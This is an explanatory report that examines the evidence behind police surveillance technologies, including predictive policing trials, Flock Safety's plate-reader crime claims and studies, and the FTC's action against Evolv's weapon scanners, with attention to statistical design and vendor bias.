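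The paper's crime totals allow a simpler comparison that keeps the benefit of the random draw:

| Division | Days with software map | Crimes per day | Days with analyst's map | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.58 | 62 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.73 | 82 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.38 | 117 | 8.43 |

Weighted across the three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on days with the software map. Even assuming that crimes happen independently, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 5%. The experiment gives good evidence that the software predicted crime better than the analysts, but not that it reduced crime more. It could easily have missed a reduction of 3% or 4%. If a day's patrols also prevented crime on the following days, some of the benefit would have carried over to days with the other map, making the difference look smaller.

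CrimeSolutions describes the difference between patrols based on the algorithm's predictions and patrols based on analysts' predictions as statistically significant. Mohler and colleagues make a weaker claim in their summary, that the algorithm-based patrols had a significant effect and the analyst-based patrols did not. For example, if one drug reduces pain by 8 points, give or take 7, and another by 4, give or take 7, only the first result is significant, but the difference between the drugs could easily be due to chance.

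### Trials in other cities

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports the research institute RAND's evaluation of a trial in Louisiana. In 2012, Shreveport's police randomly assigned one district in each of three matched pairs to use predictions. In those districts, officers on overtime worked in blocks about 120 metres across where a statistical model estimated a more than 40% chance of at least one property crime in the next month. The other three districts also ran overtime operations against property crime, but sent officers to places with recent clusters of crime. Like the Los Angeles trial, this one compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

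The evaluators found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. With six districts, they had little statistical power to detect a difference. The predictions may also have added little to an ordinary crime map, since the marked blocks hardly changed from month to month.

The districts also used the predictions differently. Two, under one commander, had dedicated two-officer cars that did not answer routine calls. The third used single-officer cars that also handled routine calls, and its monthly crime did not change significantly. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts with dedicated cars was 35% lower than in their comparison districts, a significant difference. These two districts used about 2,030 officer hours each over the whole trial, compared with 1,170 in the third. Officer hours later fell by more than 60%, and the difference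 in property crime disappeared.

The 35% doesn't show that prediction works when police put in enough effort, because the extra hours and dedicated cars might have worked just as well with the old maps. The evaluators also singled out this period and these districts after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Philadelphia later ran an experiment that was better suited to separating the effect of information from the effect of patrol. The city randomly divided its police districts into four groups. One carried on as usual. In another, officers heard at the start of their shift where the software predicted crime, but got no extra resources. The other two groups also sent a dedicated car to the predicted areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. Comparing the briefing-only districts with the unchanged ones tests the effect of the information, and comparing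 the marked-car districts with the briefing-only ones tests the effect of the added patrol. Property crime fell with marked cars by enough to matter in practice, but the drop was not statistically significant. No group sent marked cars to areas chosen from an ordinary crime map, so even a significant result could not have shown that the software was necessary.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a year-long trial in Pittsburgh. Police learned of the predicted hot spots in one half of each zone and gave them additional patrols, while hot spots in the other half had policing as usual. Researchers switched areas between the two conditions every week. This is a sound way to test whether patrolling predicted hot spots reduces violence. Testing whether the prediction itself helps would take a third condition, with the same patrols sent to hot spots identified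 by a simple count of past crimes.

### Drones and patrol robots

A police drone can send back pictures of an incident, but an officer usually has to follow. The three-to-six-minute head start claimed for Pearland's drones comes from an operator. It measures speed and does not show that anyone avoided injury.

A city could measure what the drone adds by randomising which calls get one. The dispatch system would send officers to every suitable call as usual and also launch a drone for some of them, chosen at random. Comparing the two groups of calls would show whether the early pictures led to fewer injuries or more arrests. Without randomisation, the comparison would be less reliable, because drones stay on the ground in bad weather and may be unavailable at the busiest times.

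Such a trial would need many calls. If someone is hurt after the call in about 5.5% of cases, 500 calls in each group would give a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 4,000 calls in each group. The city should also compare the drone with an extra patrol car for the same money, since a car brings an officer who can intervene, even if it arrives a minute later.

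For patrol robots, the effect of the AI is hardest to separate from the effect of being seen. A thief may avoid a car park because a large machine is driving round it, whether or not its software can detect anything. Running a dummy robot on the same route, without working sensors, would measure the effect of the robot's presence. The robot could also be compared with a parked marked car, which is a cheaper visible deterrent, and with a guard, which many owners already use.

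Suppose a company rotates these arrangements at random among similar car parks, changing them each week, and counts thefts over 100 weeks of each:

| Arrangement | Thefts |
|---|---|
| No extra security | 50 |
| Parked marked car | 43 |
| Dummy robot | 42 |
| Working robot | 40 |
| Guard | 30 |

The dummy accounts for eight of the ten thefts the robot prevents, so the sensors and software account for only two, although the seller could truthfully say that the robot reduced theft by 20%. The guard prevents twice as many thefts as the robot, which matters if they cost about the same. With counts this small, chance could easily reverse the order of the first four rows, so a real trial would need more car parks or more time. It should also run long enough for regular thieves to learn what the robot does when it detects them, because a robot that deters people only while it is unfamiliar may be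 no better than the dummy after a year.

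## Evidence produced by sellers and users

Few cities that buy a monitoring system have seen anyone test it against a dummy version or an extra patrol car. Councils usually get their figures from the company selling the system or from police who already use it. These figures may be accurate, and sellers often hold data that nobody else has. But the company wants to sell more systems, and a police chief who has just bought one wants the purchase to have been worthwhile.

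### How bias enters without anyone lying

A study can be more or less independent, depending on who paid for it, who held the data, who chose which outcome to measure and who could stop publication.

Whoever funds a study usually chooses its question. A company that sells license-plate readers has good reason to fund a count of the stolen cars its readers found, but little reason to ask whether an extra patrol car would have found as many. Even if the count is accurate, a city cannot use it alone to decide whether to buy plate readers or another patrol car.

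Sellers and users choose which of their data to share, and this can bias the results. Suppose plate readers help solve 15% of cases in half of a company's customer towns and 5% in the other half, so the true average is 10%. If police departments in the first half are more satisfied and so three times as likely to answer a survey, the average answer will be 12.5%, even if every department answers truthfully.

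The choice of outcome matters because a system can affect many kinds of crime. If a system with no effect is tested on ten independent outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement. An analyst who looks at all ten and reports only the most interesting one may not realize that this is a mistake.

Control over publication can also make an ineffective system appear to reduce crime. Suppose a company funds many studies of a system that has no effect, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. About half will show a fall in crime by chance. If the company publishes only those, the published falls will average about 8 percentage points.

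A study can be independent in some respects but not others. Flock Safety supplied the deployment data for a working paper on vehicle theft that it promotes but did not fund. PredPol's developers helped run the Los Angeles trial of their own software, but a random draw determined which map officers used each day.

### Flock's claim about 10% of crime

The best-known sales figure for plate readers is in the headline of Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (February 2024). That share amounts to more than 700,000 crimes a year. Below the headline, the company wrote more cautiously that it was "helping solve" these crimes.

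Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* describes how the company surveyed its police customers between April and June 2023 about the crimes they had solved. It removed minor offences and any answers that did not meet its criteria, which left 123 agencies. It then combined their answers with FBI crime data and used regression, which fits an equation relating one quantity to several others, to find out which agencies cleared more cases with the readers' help. One more camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. The company then applied the results to all its customers and added up the totals.

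Because the survey covered only customers, it could not show how many crimes similar agencies solve without plate readers. Regression does not fix this, because agencies with many cameras per officer may be wealthy suburbs whose detectives have few cases each and would solve more of them anyway. The outcome is also a problem, because a town that doubles its cameras will probably have more cases in which a reader helped, even if it solves no more crimes in total. More of the cars detectives were already looking for will have passed a camera.

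The last step assumes that 123 agencies represent thousands of others. In Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024), the sociologist Sarah Brayne compared the approach to predicting an election by asking one's friends. The agencies left after filtering were an even narrower group, because they needed usable counts of the crimes they solved.

The 10% figure also looks too large. Flock acknowledges that most reported crimes go unsolved. If American police solve a quarter of reported crimes, 10% of reported crime is 40% of all solved crime in the country, including crime in places without Flock cameras.

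Flock's press release, published by the trade site Security Informed, described the research as "validated by independent criminology research experts" at two Texas universities. According to IPVM, which covers the security industry, the paper listed two authors, both Flock employees, and acknowledged the "consultation" of the two academics, Johnny Nhan and Richard Helfers. Nhan soon expressed doubts, and 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* quotes him as saying, "I personally would have done things much differently."

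Nhan also said that police departments' information was "too varied and incomplete" for any meaningful statistical analysis, so he had changed his plans for further research on Flock. This is a serious objection to the 10% figure, which came from the same kind of information.

Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime*, a hostile commentary that quotes 404 Media's reporting at length, adds that the two academics joined late in the process. Flock recommended police departments for them to talk to for their next paper, and Nhan told one department he would like to see data with a "big swing" after it adopted the cameras. A researcher may have good reasons to want a clear example, but a sample of departments with big swings would exaggerate the average effect.

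### The 2026 census

Flock Safety's *Shape a safer future, together* (2025), an October presentation to Houston, states that 15% of reported US crime is solved with the company's technology, or more than 2,800 crimes a day. A footnote attributes the method to "the TCU study", apparently the 2024 paper, since TCU is Nhan's university. The data behind the new figure are confidential.

Flock Safety published much more about its method in *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), which it calls a census. Nearly 700 agencies in 43 states responded. Flock estimates that about one in five cases that police cleared in its customers' jurisdictions "involved" its technology.

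That estimate comes from 307 agencies that gave a percentage. The survey asked for percentages from agencies that did not formally track these cases, so the figure appears to rest on judgement rather than counts. Flock sensibly weighted each answer by the number of cases the agency had cleared, according to FBI data. If one department clears 5,000 cases and estimates 10%, and another clears 200 and estimates 40%, the simple average is 25% but the weighted average is 11%. The weighting does not make the agencies' individual estimates more accurate.

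Flock checked that the agencies in its sample were similar in population size to its customers as a whole, but did not report checking whether they were more enthusiastic. The 307 agencies are about 6% of the more than 5,000 that Flock counts as users. Flock separately estimated that its technology helps find about 10,000 missing people a year. It recalculated this estimate 1,000 times with different selections of the responding agencies and got a range of 8,000 to 19,600. The range shows how much the estimate depends on which respondents are included, but not how respondents differ from agencies that never replied.

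The census casts further doubt on Flock's earlier claims. The company estimates that its customers' jurisdictions account for a little over 40% of national crime. If their clearance rates are typical, a fifth of their cleared cases is about 8% of all cleared cases in the country. If police clear a quarter of reported crimes, that is 2% of reported crime, far below the 10% and 15% Flock claimed earlier. Cases in which Flock customers helped other agencies would add to the 2%, but they would have to be several times as numerous to reach even 10%.

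The figure of 2,800 crimes a day comes to about a million a year, which is also roughly Flock's total for 2025 in the census, so the two may have the same origin. The census total covers investigations and incidents that Flock's technology "supported", including some where it produced only a lead. If the figures do have the same origin, the Houston presentation described many cases as solved that the census counts only as supported.

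Flock also writes that its estimate of a million "aligns with" the FBI's preliminary figures, which show violent crime falling by 9.3% in 2025. Those figures don't confirm the estimate, because Flock used the FBI's decline as an input.

### What "involved in" leaves open

A detective may use a plate reader in a case that a witness, a fingerprint or a phone record would have solved anyway. The number of extra cases solved is therefore

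extra cases solved = cases involving the readers × share that would otherwise have gone unsolved

Suppose a town has 1,000 reported crimes and police clear 250 of them, 50 with some help from plate readers, which matches the census figure of one in five. The readers raised the clearance rate from 24% to 25% if police would have cleared 40 of those 50 anyway, and from 20% to 25% if police would have cleared none of them. Asking officers whether the readers were involved cannot show which of these happened.

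The readers could also affect cases in which nobody used them. Police may clear more of the other 200 cases if the readers save detectives time, or fewer if they produce many useless leads. An evaluator therefore needs to compare total clearance rates with and without the readers.

Piza describes an analysis of one large agency that started from investigations instead of cleared cases. Detectives documented using plate readers in 5% to 7% of eligible investigations, and the readers contributed to clearing about 19% of those.

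| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock, 2024 | Crimes solved using Flock | Reported crimes, US | 10% |
| Flock, 2025 | Crimes solved using Flock | Reported crimes, US | 15% |
| Flock census, 2026 | Cleared cases involving Flock | Cleared cases in customers' jurisdictions | 20% |
| Large agency, in Piza | Investigations with documented use of readers | Eligible investigations | 5–7% |
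| Large agency, in Piza | Cases that readers helped to clear | Investigations with documented use of readers | 19% |

The 19% and the census's 20% measure different things. In the large agency, readers contributed to clearing 19% of the 5% to 7% of eligible investigations, or about 1% of all eligible investigations. If police cleared a fifth of all eligible investigations, the readers helped with roughly 5% to 7% of the cleared cases, at most about a third of the census figure. The true share may be higher because detectives do not always record which tools they used, and it could also be higher in a town with a denser camera network.

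Piza also cites a study of Atlantic City, New Jersey, where police put plate readers on every road into and out of the city. The clearance rate for shootings did not change significantly. *LPR Deployment in the Field*, from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, is somewhat more favourable, citing tentative evidence of modest improvements in clearance rates for car theft and robbery. Plate readers probably help solve some cases that would otherwise go unsolved, but Flock's figures can't show how many.

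Flock argues that debate about police technology relies too much on anecdotes from both sides, and that the company with the largest network has a responsibility to publish structured evidence. It describes some of its totals as "directional estimates", calls the method a starting point and invites criticism from researchers. This defence has some merit. Many departments don't track what their plate readers contribute, so a survey may be the only quick way to learn how widely departments use them. The results could also help researchers decide which offences to study. But Flock's headline figures circulate without its caveats about the estimates and the method.

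### What success stories can show

The Houston presentation includes the case of a baby kidnapped in Chamblee, Georgia, in August 2020. Authorities issued an alert at 12:33 pm, police searched Flock's records at 1:01 and located the suspect's vehicle at 2:30, and the baby was back with its family by 6:00. This is good evidence that plate readers can help in a kidnapping. Learning how often they help would require a list of all kidnappings in towns with readers, including those in which the search found nothing. Estimating how often they are decisive would also require knowing how long police take to find suspects without them.

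Success stories about crime rates are weaker evidence, because they are before-and-after comparisons and the seller picks which ones to tell. Suppose 5,000 towns install a system that has no effect, and each town's crime total rises or falls by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10%. Crime would fall by 20% or more in over 100 of those towns, and the seller could publish accurate figures from them even though the system caused none of the declines.

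In San Marino, California, residential burglaries fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021, after Flock's cameras arrived. The company advertised a 70% fall in all crime there, which the town's police chief told Forbes was not accurate. Forbes compared whole years and found 60 burglaries in 2019, before the cameras, and 63 in 2023. Neither Flock nor Forbes used a comparison town, but the Forbes figures show how much the company's claim depended on a single five-month period.

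Flock credited its cameras with a 43% fall in crime in one neighbourhood of Dayton, Ohio, between 2018 and 2020, although the cameras arrived only in March 2020. Crime there fell 28% from 2019 to 2020, measured from March to July, when the pandemic was keeping people at home. When Forbes pointed out that crime in Fort Worth, Texas, had risen after the cameras arrived, Flock's spokesman blamed the pandemic and the unrest that followed. That may be right, but the pandemic could equally explain the fall in Dayton.

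The spokesman also said that the case studies were meant to show how different communities use the technology, not to predict the same results elsewhere. Investors have used such stories more freely. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in Flock, says that results "can speak for themselves" and then cites Lakewood, Washington, which in 2025 had its first year without a homicide in at least two decades. A town that averages three homicides a year would have none about one year in 20 by chance.

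### Whether weak designs and developers inflate results

*Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?*, a 2001 review by Weisburd and colleagues, found that studies with weaker designs tended to report larger benefits. In *Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice* (2011), Welsh, Peel and colleagues repeated the test on 136 evaluations of surveillance in public areas, a field that includes CCTV. They found a correlation of −0.175 between the strength of the design and the size of the benefit. Ignoring ties, if two of these studies were picked at random, the one with the stronger design would report the smaller benefit about 59% of the time.

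Studies with weaker designs tend to report more favourable results, but there are many exceptions, and the tendency can't be used to correct any single study. None of the 136 evaluations was a randomised trial, so the test compared only less rigorous designs. Weak designs could also be more common where a measure works best. For example, a car park owner who adds cameras, lights and guards together may get a large benefit and never look for a comparison site.

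Evidence on developers comes mostly from other fields. Wilson, Marryat and Thompson found that studies of a parenting programme reported much smaller effects on children when the researchers were independent of its developers. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, discuss two explanations the criminologist Manuel Eisner had considered for this pattern in crime prevention. The "cynical view" is that developers' financial or ideological conflicts of interest bias their analysis. The "high fidelity view" is that a programme works better when its developers are there to make sure people carry it out properly.

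Sherman and Strang add that developers may choose sites where the local staff are competent. Independent evaluators may also have biases of their own, since a negative result about a popular programme can attract more attention than a positive one. They give the example of a 1970s police patrol experiment in Kansas City, whose independent evaluators reported that patrol levels had no effect on crime. With only 15 patrol beats, the study was too small to detect substantial effects. By Sherman and Strang's account, the result misled researchers for almost two decades.

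Their main counterexample is a set of 12 randomised trials of restorative justice, in which offenders meet or communicate with their victims. Independent evaluators analysed eight of the trials and found more benefit than the developers found in the other four. But Sherman and Strang were the developers, and they say that Sherman read the evaluators' draft report on seven of the trials and suggested counting how often people reoffended, instead of only whether they did. The added analysis showed 27% fewer reconvictions. Counting repeat offences may well be the better measure, but a developer proposed it after seeing a draft, so the example does not cleanly separate independent evaluators from developers. Sherman and Strang note that almost none of these details had appeared in print, which makes it hard for readers to judge how independent a study was.

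For a city buying a monitoring system, the conditions of a seller's pilot matter almost as much as whether the seller exaggerated the results. If the pilot did well because the company's engineers were on site every day and the police department was unusually capable, the result is real, but a city without those advantages should expect less.

### Evolv and the demand for substantiation

In the United States, a seller may have to defend its claims to a regulator. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, whose AI weapon scanners were in more than 800 schools, alleging that it had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity,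 which led to a false alarm rate of 50%. If half the pupils in a school of 1,000 set off the alarm each morning, staff have to check 500 people, which removes much of the promised labour saving.

Evolv had also advertised a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a university research centre, as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

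NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares two versions of the results for Evolv's scanner. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did relatively well, but withheld a 52-page report that became public only after someone released it by mistake. The longer report shows that the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives. Even if every figure in the shorter report was accurate, a school worried about knives would not have learned from it how often the scanner missed them.

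Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told NBC Chicago that it disagreed with them and that the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires the company to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about performance, meaning tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered with everything else reliably known, so Evolv could not rely on a favourable test and ignore an unfavourable one.

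The order does not require Evolv to publish its evidence, and it does not apply to other companies. To claim that its scanners detect knives, Evolv would need only evidence that they do, not evidence that fewer pupils are stabbed.

The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In March 2025, Evolv Technology announced that only five of the 65 eligible customers had done so, and presented this as a sign of the scanners' value. The low number of cancellations suggests that most customers were content, or at least preferred not to switch. But a school that has had no stabbings cannot tell whether the scanner is the reason.

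### Questions for a seller

"Our readers help to solve one case in five" is hard to test. "In the first year, police here will clear three more of every 100 reported car thefts than police in similar towns without readers" is a claim that could turn out to be false. A buyer can get from one to the other by asking:

- Which harm or clearance rate should change, by how much and by when?
- What is the percentage a share of: reported crimes, cleared cases, or only the cases in which someone used the system?
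- How many of those cases would police have solved without it, and how does the seller know?
- What was the system compared with, and would the same money have bought more officers or detectives?
- Which customers are missing from the figures, including those that cancelled or never replied?
- Who chose the sites, dates and outcomes, and did they choose before seeing the results?
- Can an outside researcher obtain the data and publish the findings without the seller's permission?
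- What result would the seller accept as a failure?

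## Learning from staggered adoption: plate readers and car theft

Police agencies start using plate readers at different times. One town might switch them on in March 2021, another in June 2022, and a third never. Researchers call this staggered adoption, and they can use it as a partial substitute for an experiment, which gives them another way to estimate the readers' effect. If car theft drops in a single town after activation, the cause may be something else that happened that month. If it drops after activation in a hundred towns on many different dates, local coincidences should mostly cancel out. A national event can't easily explain the drop either, because it would have reached all the towns at once. But this method can't separate the readers' effect from the effect of anything that regularly accompanies them, such as a new car-theft squad.

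### Event studies and pre-trends

An event study lines up towns by the number of months since each one activated its readers, instead of by calendar date. For each month k,

estimated effect in month k = change among adopters since the baseline period − change in comparison towns over the same calendar months

Researchers plot these estimates in order, with a confidence interval around each. The estimates for the months before activation test the method. Readers should not reduce theft before they are switched on, so these estimates should be close to zero. If they are not, there is a pre-trend, meaning that theft was already changing differently among the adopters.

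Suppose that two groups of towns both end up with 11% fewer car thefts than their comparison towns would predict:

| Difference from comparison towns | Six months before | One month before | Three months after | Twelve months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 0% | −8% | −11% |
| Group B | 0% | −5% | −7% | −11% |

In group A, car theft fell when the plate readers began operating. In group B, almost half of the fall came before the readers began operating, and whatever caused that early fall may also have caused the rest.

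*Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?* (2024) gives an example of a clear result, from a New York programme whose outreach workers mediate disputes before they lead to shootings. Shootings in the police precincts with the programme fell by 17% relative to the other precincts in its first year, and were still 14% to 16% lower three or more years later.

Estimates near zero before activation are reassuring but not conclusive. If the towns have few thefts, the intervals may be too wide to rule out a pre-trend. Towns that start a theft squad in the same month as their readers would also look just like group A.

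### Why older regressions can give the wrong answer

Until a few years ago, most researchers analysed staggered adoption by fitting one equation to all the data:

thefts = town's usual level + level common to all towns that year + effect × (1 with readers, 0 without)

This works if the effect is the same every year, but can fail badly if the effect changes. Suppose two towns would each have 100 thefts a month without plate readers, and the readers prevent 10 thefts a month in their first year and 30 in their second.

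| Thefts a month | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (readers from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Town B (readers from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, theft falls by 10 in A and stays level in B, which gives the correct effect of −10. But the regression also uses A as the comparison for B between years 2 and 3, when A already has readers. Theft falls by 10 in B and by 20 in A, so B's readers appear to have caused 10 extra thefts. The regression averages the two results and estimates an effect of zero, even though the readers prevented thefts in both towns.

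Newer methods compare each adopter only with towns that have not yet adopted readers or never do. Suppose a town C has no readers and stays at 100 thefts throughout. Comparing A and B with C gives −10 for A's first year, −30 for A's second and −10 for B's first, all of which are correct. The researcher must then decide how to average these estimates, including whether a large city should count for more than a small town.

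### The study of 216 police agencies

The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, used this approach in a 2026 working paper, *Automated license plate readers, vehicle theft, and clearance*. Flock Safety gave them installation records showing the month between 2017 and 2023 when each of 216 police agencies activated its first camera. They combined these dates with the monthly crime figures that agencies report to the FBI.

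The sample also contains 3,108 agencies that did not install Flock cameras in those years, according to *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Justice. The institute is a libertarian law firm that campaigns for limits on plate readers. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams put the control group at 1,800 agencies "in the same population range". Both numbers can be right if the other 1,300 or so agencies were too large or too small to compare with any adopter.

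Only 168 of the 216 adopters have data from both before and after activation, so only they provide before-and-after evidence. Agencies also installed cameras gradually. The median agency had six cameras in its first month and 23 after a year.

| Outcome | Estimated change in the year after activation |
|---|---|
| Car thefts | −11% |
| Ratio of car thefts to other property crime | −5.2% |
| Share of car thefts cleared by arrest | +15.9% |
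| Median recovery time, among recovered cars | −0.28 days (about seven hours) |

The increase in clearance is small in absolute terms. American police cleared 8.2% of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023, and Works in Progress' *A cop's case for Flock* calculates that a 15.9% rise would bring this to 9.5%. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) describes the result as a 15.9% rise in arrests, but the figure refers to the share of thefts that police clear, which also rises if thefts fall and the number cleared stays the same. If police in a city clear 82 of 1,000 car thefts one year, and the next year thefts fall by 11% to 890 and police clear 9.5% of them, they clear 85, three more than before.

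This calculation is rough, because the two estimates may weight agencies differently. But if it is approximately right, locking up more thieves can't explain the fall in theft, since three extra cleared cases would have to prevent 110 thefts. Either the cameras deterred thieves, or theft fell for some other reason and the clearance rate rose mainly because police had fewer thefts to solve.

Recovery also improved less than the headline suggests. Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in recovery among all stolen cars, including those never found. Yet in Flock's own census, more than 40% of agencies said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. If both findings are right, police or owners would have found many of those cars anyway.

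### Trends that began before the cameras

West's first objection is that the improvements began before the cameras were in use. Compared with other agencies, the adopters' clearance rates began to rise three months before the first camera was active, and car thefts were already falling in the four months before that camera was turned on. The differences in those months were statistically significant.

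Suppose theft in the adopting towns was falling by one percentage point a month relative to the other towns, for reasons unrelated to the plate readers, and continued to fall at that rate after activation. Over the next twelve months, it would average 6.5% below its level at activation, even if the readers had no effect.

Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge the problem for clearance and offer four possible explanations: preparatory work, errors in the recorded dates, pilot cameras, or a wider campaign against car theft that included buying the cameras. Under the first three, some of the readers' effect came before the official start date, so the estimate may even be too small. Under the fourth, the estimate attributes the campaign's effect to the readers. Mourtgos and Adams cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

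The two pre-trends may also have a single cause. If agencies tended to order cameras after an unusually bad few months, thefts would then have fallen through regression to the mean. And if police kept clearing the same number of thefts as the total fell, the clearance rate would have risen with no improvement in detective work.

### Other measures and the Kia thefts

A police chief worried about car theft may buy cameras, set up a special squad and ask prosecutors for tougher charges in the same spring. West argues that the study cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of such measures. Including many agencies does not solve this problem if most of them combined cameras with other measures. Agencies that ran campaigns against car theft without buying cameras would be a useful comparison. So would towns that signed contracts at the same time but waited different lengths of time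 for permits, since permit delays have little to do with car theft.

West also argues, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, that the pandemic and the social media videos showing how to steal certain Kia and Hyundai cars may have made car theft rise and fall at different times in different towns. If they had affected every town equally and at once, comparing agencies would have removed the effect. But suppose thefts surged in one city in early 2022 and in another a year later. If the first city bought cameras at the peak, its thefts would then fall while the second city's were still rising, and the cameras would appear to have prevented thefts even if they did nothing.

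This may have affected the results in either direction, and nobody has shown how much. Some police records give the make of a stolen car, so analyzing thefts of other makes would show whether the decline depends on Kias and Hyundais.

### An effect that depends on the weights

The 11% fall in theft appears only when agencies with more car theft get more weight in the average. According to West, the number of thefts shows no statistically significant change when agencies are weighted equally or by population.

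This sounds like a contradiction, but the averages answer different questions. Suppose two places with 100,000 residents each install readers:

| | Thefts expected without readers | Thefts with readers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1,000 | 880 | −12% |
| Suburb | 50 | 55 | +10% |
| Both together | 1,050 | 935 | −11% |

The two places together had 11% fewer thefts than they would have had without readers, which is the right figure for judging how many thefts the readers prevented in total. The average change per place was only −1%, the mean of −12% and +10%, and weighting by population gives the same result because the populations are equal. A council that knows nothing about how it differs from other adopters should expect a change closer to −1% than to −11%.

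A council usually knows whether its town has a lot of car theft, and would do best to look at similar places. Flock says the effect was concentrated where car theft had been heaviest, and concludes that the readers help most where the problem is worst. That is plausible, since more stolen cars pass the cameras there, but the Kia wave would produce the same pattern. So would regression to the mean, if theft was measured in the months just before activation. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could rank agencies by their car theft several years before the agencies bought cameras.

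Weighting by theft also makes the result depend on fewer agencies. Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If ten of the 168 agencies had half of all thefts, split equally among them, and the other 158 split the rest equally, the effective number of agencies would be about 38. Theft squads in a few large cities could then noticeably affect the national estimate.

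Small agencies have few thefts, so their percentage changes are erratic. An average that gives every agency equal weight can hide a real effect of several per cent, so the results with the other weights do not show that readers have no effect in a typical town.

### The check against other property crime

Mourtgos and Adams also measured car theft as a ratio to other property crime. If crime in general was falling in the adopting towns, or police had become slower to record it, both parts of the ratio should fall together. Car theft fell by 5.2% relative to other property crime. On this measure, adopters and comparison agencies had followed fairly similar paths before activation, and West accepts that one could view the result as credible evidence of an effect.

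The ratio fell by less than half as much as the number of thefts. If both estimates weight agencies in the same way, other property crime must have fallen by about 6%, because 0.89 ÷ 0.94 is about 0.95. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that the change in other property crime was not statistically significant. About half of the fall in car theft may have been part of a wider fall in property crime. Alternatively, the readers may also have reduced other property crime, in which case the ratio understates their benefit. Carr notes that police can store plate records for use in other investigations, so the readers might also deter burglars who travel by car.

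The ratio adjusts for causes that affect all property crime, but it cannot rule out the most likely alternative explanations, a theft squad or the end of the Kia wave, because either would reduce car theft without changing shoplifting.

Plate readers from other companies may also bias the results the other way. The comparison agencies had no Flock cameras, but some probably had other readers. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* cites a 2020 survey in which nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with at least 500 deputies used plate readers, as did every police department serving more than a million people. A comparison agency that installed other readers during the study would make Flock's cameras look less effective than they are, while one that had the same readers throughout would cause no bias if their effect was stable.

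The 5.2% estimate is the most defensible result in the paper. In a city with 1,000 car thefts a year, it would mean about 50 fewer, compared with 110 if the 11% estimate were right. It is probably more likely than not that networks of fixed readers prevent some car theft where theft is common, but the study does not establish this. Mourtgos and Adams write only that the readers are "associated with" lower theft, and warn that agencies "may purchase cameras in response to the outcomes being studied". The randomised trials that led CrimeSolutions to its "Ineffective" rating tested readers on patrol cars, so they do not conflict with this result.

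### Buffalo, Charlotte and Atlantic City

Earlier studies of fixed or roadside readers each covered one city, which left them more exposed to local coincidences.

Andrew Wheeler and Scott Phillips studied roadblocks equipped with plate readers in Buffalo, New York. Reason Foundation reports that violent crime fell at those locations in a simple before-and-after comparison, but rose in an analysis that adjusted for the seasons. Non-violent crime also rose. Wheeler and Phillips called their results mixed. Because the violent crime result changes direction with a reasonable change of method, it is little use as evidence for or against the readers.

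Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum examined investigations in Charlotte, North Carolina, after police installed nearly 100 fixed plate readers. They analysed how long each case stayed open, which let them include unsolved cases. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the installation, particularly where there were many readers. But once Koper and Lum accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance, and the number of cameras in an area was almost unrelated to the number of cases solved. Charlotte also had a real-time crime centre and many ordinary cameras, so the readers may have added little to what detectives already had.

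Atlantic City, New Jersey, has the most favourable results. In the two years before police put plate readers on all its entry roads, 53% of shootings involved vehicles. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An evaluation of a major expansion*, used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether crime departs from it. They found reductions in shootings, car theft and property crime, but not in violent crime overall. According to Works in Progress, monthly averages fell by 20% for car theft, 34% for property crime and almost 40% for fatal shootings. Alerts also led to 72 traffic stops, in which police found 40 stolen vehicles and nine stolen plates.

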